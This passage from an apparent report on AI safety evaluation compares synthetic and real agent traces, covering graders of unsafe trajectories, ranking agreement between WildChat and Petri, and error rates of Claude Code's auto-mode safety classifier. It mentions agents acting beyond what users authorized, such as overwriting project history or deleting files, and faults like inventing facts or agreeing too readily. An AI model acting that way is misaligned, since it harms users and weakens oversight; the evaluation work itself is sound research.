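Rewriting a whole conversation as one request also avoids the need for a simulated user. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *EnterpriseClawBench*, using employees' sessions at an AI startup from March to May 2026. Of 5,291 candidate tasks, they kept 852 that were self-contained and had recoverable files. Agents work on these in a sandbox. Fixed rules check, for example, that the finished file opens, and language models judge its quality from the text or screenshots. The best combination of model and harness scored 0.663 out of 1 on a hand-checked subset of 120 tasks.

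The rewriting removes the user's corrections and changes of mind. A complete request also gives an agent less reason to guess what the user wants, and several of the deletions described earlier began with a wrong guess.

The synthetic tasks furthest from real traces are invented outright. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) listed 8 sources of risk, 14 kinds of failure and 10 kinds of harm, and combined them with a pool of 2,084 tools. Language models then wrote entire trajectories, including the tool results, with safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. Human reviewers checked all 1,000 trajectories and changed five of the safe-or-unsafe labels.

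ATBench tests graders instead of agents, since the model only reads a finished trajectory and decides whether it is unsafe. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, at 76.7 percent. It recognized 87 percent of the unsafe trajectories but also flagged about 40 percent of the safe ones. Half of ATBench's trajectories are unsafe by design. If only one trajectory in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-5.4 would flag about 400 of every 1,000, and at most one of those would be unsafe. It would probably do better on ordinary traffic, where few safe sessions resemble unsafe ones as closely as they do in ATBench, but ATBench doesn't measure how much better.

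### Three standards for a substitute

A synthetic substitute for a trace can meet three standards. It can resemble the real data, rank models in the same order, or give the same misbehavior rates. If the rates are the same for every model, the ranking must be too. But a substitute can resemble the real data and still rank models differently, or rank them in the same order and still give different rates. The table gives an invented example in failures per 100,000 turns.

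| Workload | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 10 | 20 |
| Substitute with the same topics, lengths and tools, in which no tool ever breaks | 8 | 4 |
| Substitute made of deliberately hard tasks | 500 | 600 |

Model B misbehaves mainly when a tool breaks. The first synthetic substitute looks like the trace but reverses the ranking of the two models. The second ranks them correctly, but its misbehavior rates are 50 times too high for A and 30 times too high for B, so B looks only slightly worse than A.

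The recent systems show both gaps. People who compared SWE-Together's simulated users with real ones mistook the simulated user for the real one 46 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Yet in the test by Kim and colleagues, the same design hardly distinguished an agent that avoided what the user had objected to from one that repeated it. In EnterpriseClawBench, the full task set and the hand-checked subset gave broadly the same ranking, but with the same harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.749 on the full set and at most 0.64 on the subset. In TraceDance, lowering the passing score from 4 to 3 raised the pass rate for checking before proceeding from 8.1 to 26.8 percent but did not change which model came first overall.

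Wang and colleagues provide measures for all three standards in SynAE. One measure of resemblance compares how often each tool appears. If tool *t* makes up a share *p<sub>t</sub>* of calls in the real data and *p*′<sub>*t*</sub> in the synthetic data, the distance is

½ Σ |*p<sub>t</sub>* − *p*′<sub>*t*</sub>|,

which is 0 for identical shares and 1 if the datasets have no tools in common. Suppose real agents make a backup before each deletion and synthetic ones make it afterward. The distance is 0, although the synthetic agents are far more dangerous. SynAE therefore also compares which tool tends to follow which.

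SynAE compares agent rankings by running several agents on the real and synthetic datasets and calculating the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed. It compares success rates by averaging the absolute difference between each agent's rates on the two datasets. It also measures variety and whether the tool calls and answers in the dataset accomplish the task, which it calls validity.

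In the word-masking test described earlier, masking more words in a set of travel requests moved the pattern of tool calls further from the original, but the ranking of agents stayed largely the same. This is a rather easy test of ranking because it used only three agents of clearly different ability, and random scores would order three agents correctly one time in six. Variety also increased as resemblance fell, so the researchers conclude that no single measure is enough.

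In another example, they changed "art attractions" to "sporting attractions" in a request, but the next message still asked whether the user preferred museums or concerts. Such edits made the data more varied but reduced the share of valid tasks to 82 percent. Having GPT-4o-mini write new conversations raised that share to 99 percent. The "real" data in these experiments came from existing benchmarks, so the results don't show how well the measures work on deployment traces.

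### When WildChat and Petri agree

WildChat and Petri are very different workloads, but they rank models similarly. Sheahan and Carroll had models continue 10,000 ordinary WildChat conversations and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any misaligned behavior. For 11 of the models, they could compare the results with published scores from Petri, whose invented conversations are designed to provoke serious misbehavior. The Spearman correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. If there were no ties, these figures mean that moving one model by two places would make the rankings identical.

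Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may contain a broad signal of a model's safety that also predicts its behavior when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily, in which case both tests measure general quality and provide little information about rare, serious failures.

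The second explanation seems more likely, because an overall score can hide large differences between behaviors. In TraceDance, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first overall and Kimi-K3 eighth, but Kimi-K3 passed 57.8 percent of the cases about applying a fix named in an error message, compared with 27.8 percent for Opus. Evaluators could test the two explanations by ranking models on Petri's most serious behaviors alone. If the correlation with WildChat then fell sharply, common faults would be the better explanation.

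The choice of grader probably matters less. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the WildChat test with o3 as the grader, the order of all 15 models hardly changed. Both graders came from OpenAI, though, so they could share a bias, such as favoring other OpenAI models. Agreement with real deployment was weaker. Within single categories of misbehavior, the WildChat and production rankings of OpenAI's models had an average correlation of only 0.57.

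### 52 real incidents and 1,000 invented ones

Evaluators often have to choose between a few real cases and many invented ones. Claude Code normally asks users for approval before running a command, and they grant it 93 percent of the time. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the classifier's results on three test sets.

| Test set | Size | Classifier's errors |
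|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The set of real incidents is small because a model has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to notice. Nine misses out of 52 is 17 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent. The miss rate for the invented attempts is 5.7 percent, with an interval of about 4 to 7 percent. The invented set tests a different behavior, so its narrower interval doesn't make 5.7 percent a better estimate of the risk from overeager agents, and the gap between the two rates doesn't show that invented cases are easier.

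Suppose the true miss rate is 17 percent, and an evaluator writes 1,000 synthetic cases of the right behavior that are slightly too easy, so that the classifier misses 12 percent of them on average. The typical error, combining the bias of five percentage points with chance, is

√(5² + 1²) ≈ 5.1 points.

A random sample of 52 real cases has a typical error of 5.2 points, so it is about as accurate as the synthetic set. Using 500 real cases would reduce the error to 1.7 points, but adding more synthetic cases would never bring the synthetic set's error below 5 points.

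The 52 incidents came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they are not a random sample and exclude incidents nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the classifier and to decide what information to give it, which may make the 17 percent figure too optimistic.

The real incidents were most useful for showing why the classifier failed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. An evaluator could write hundreds of synthetic cases with similarly ambiguous permission, and use new incidents to check whether the miss rate on those cases is realistic.

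Anthropic has since added larger tests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports attacks by internal and outside testers, a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, and an analysis of real sessions. Auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure. The baseline was an average user clicking through requests, so the results are weaker evidence about people who read every command before approving it.
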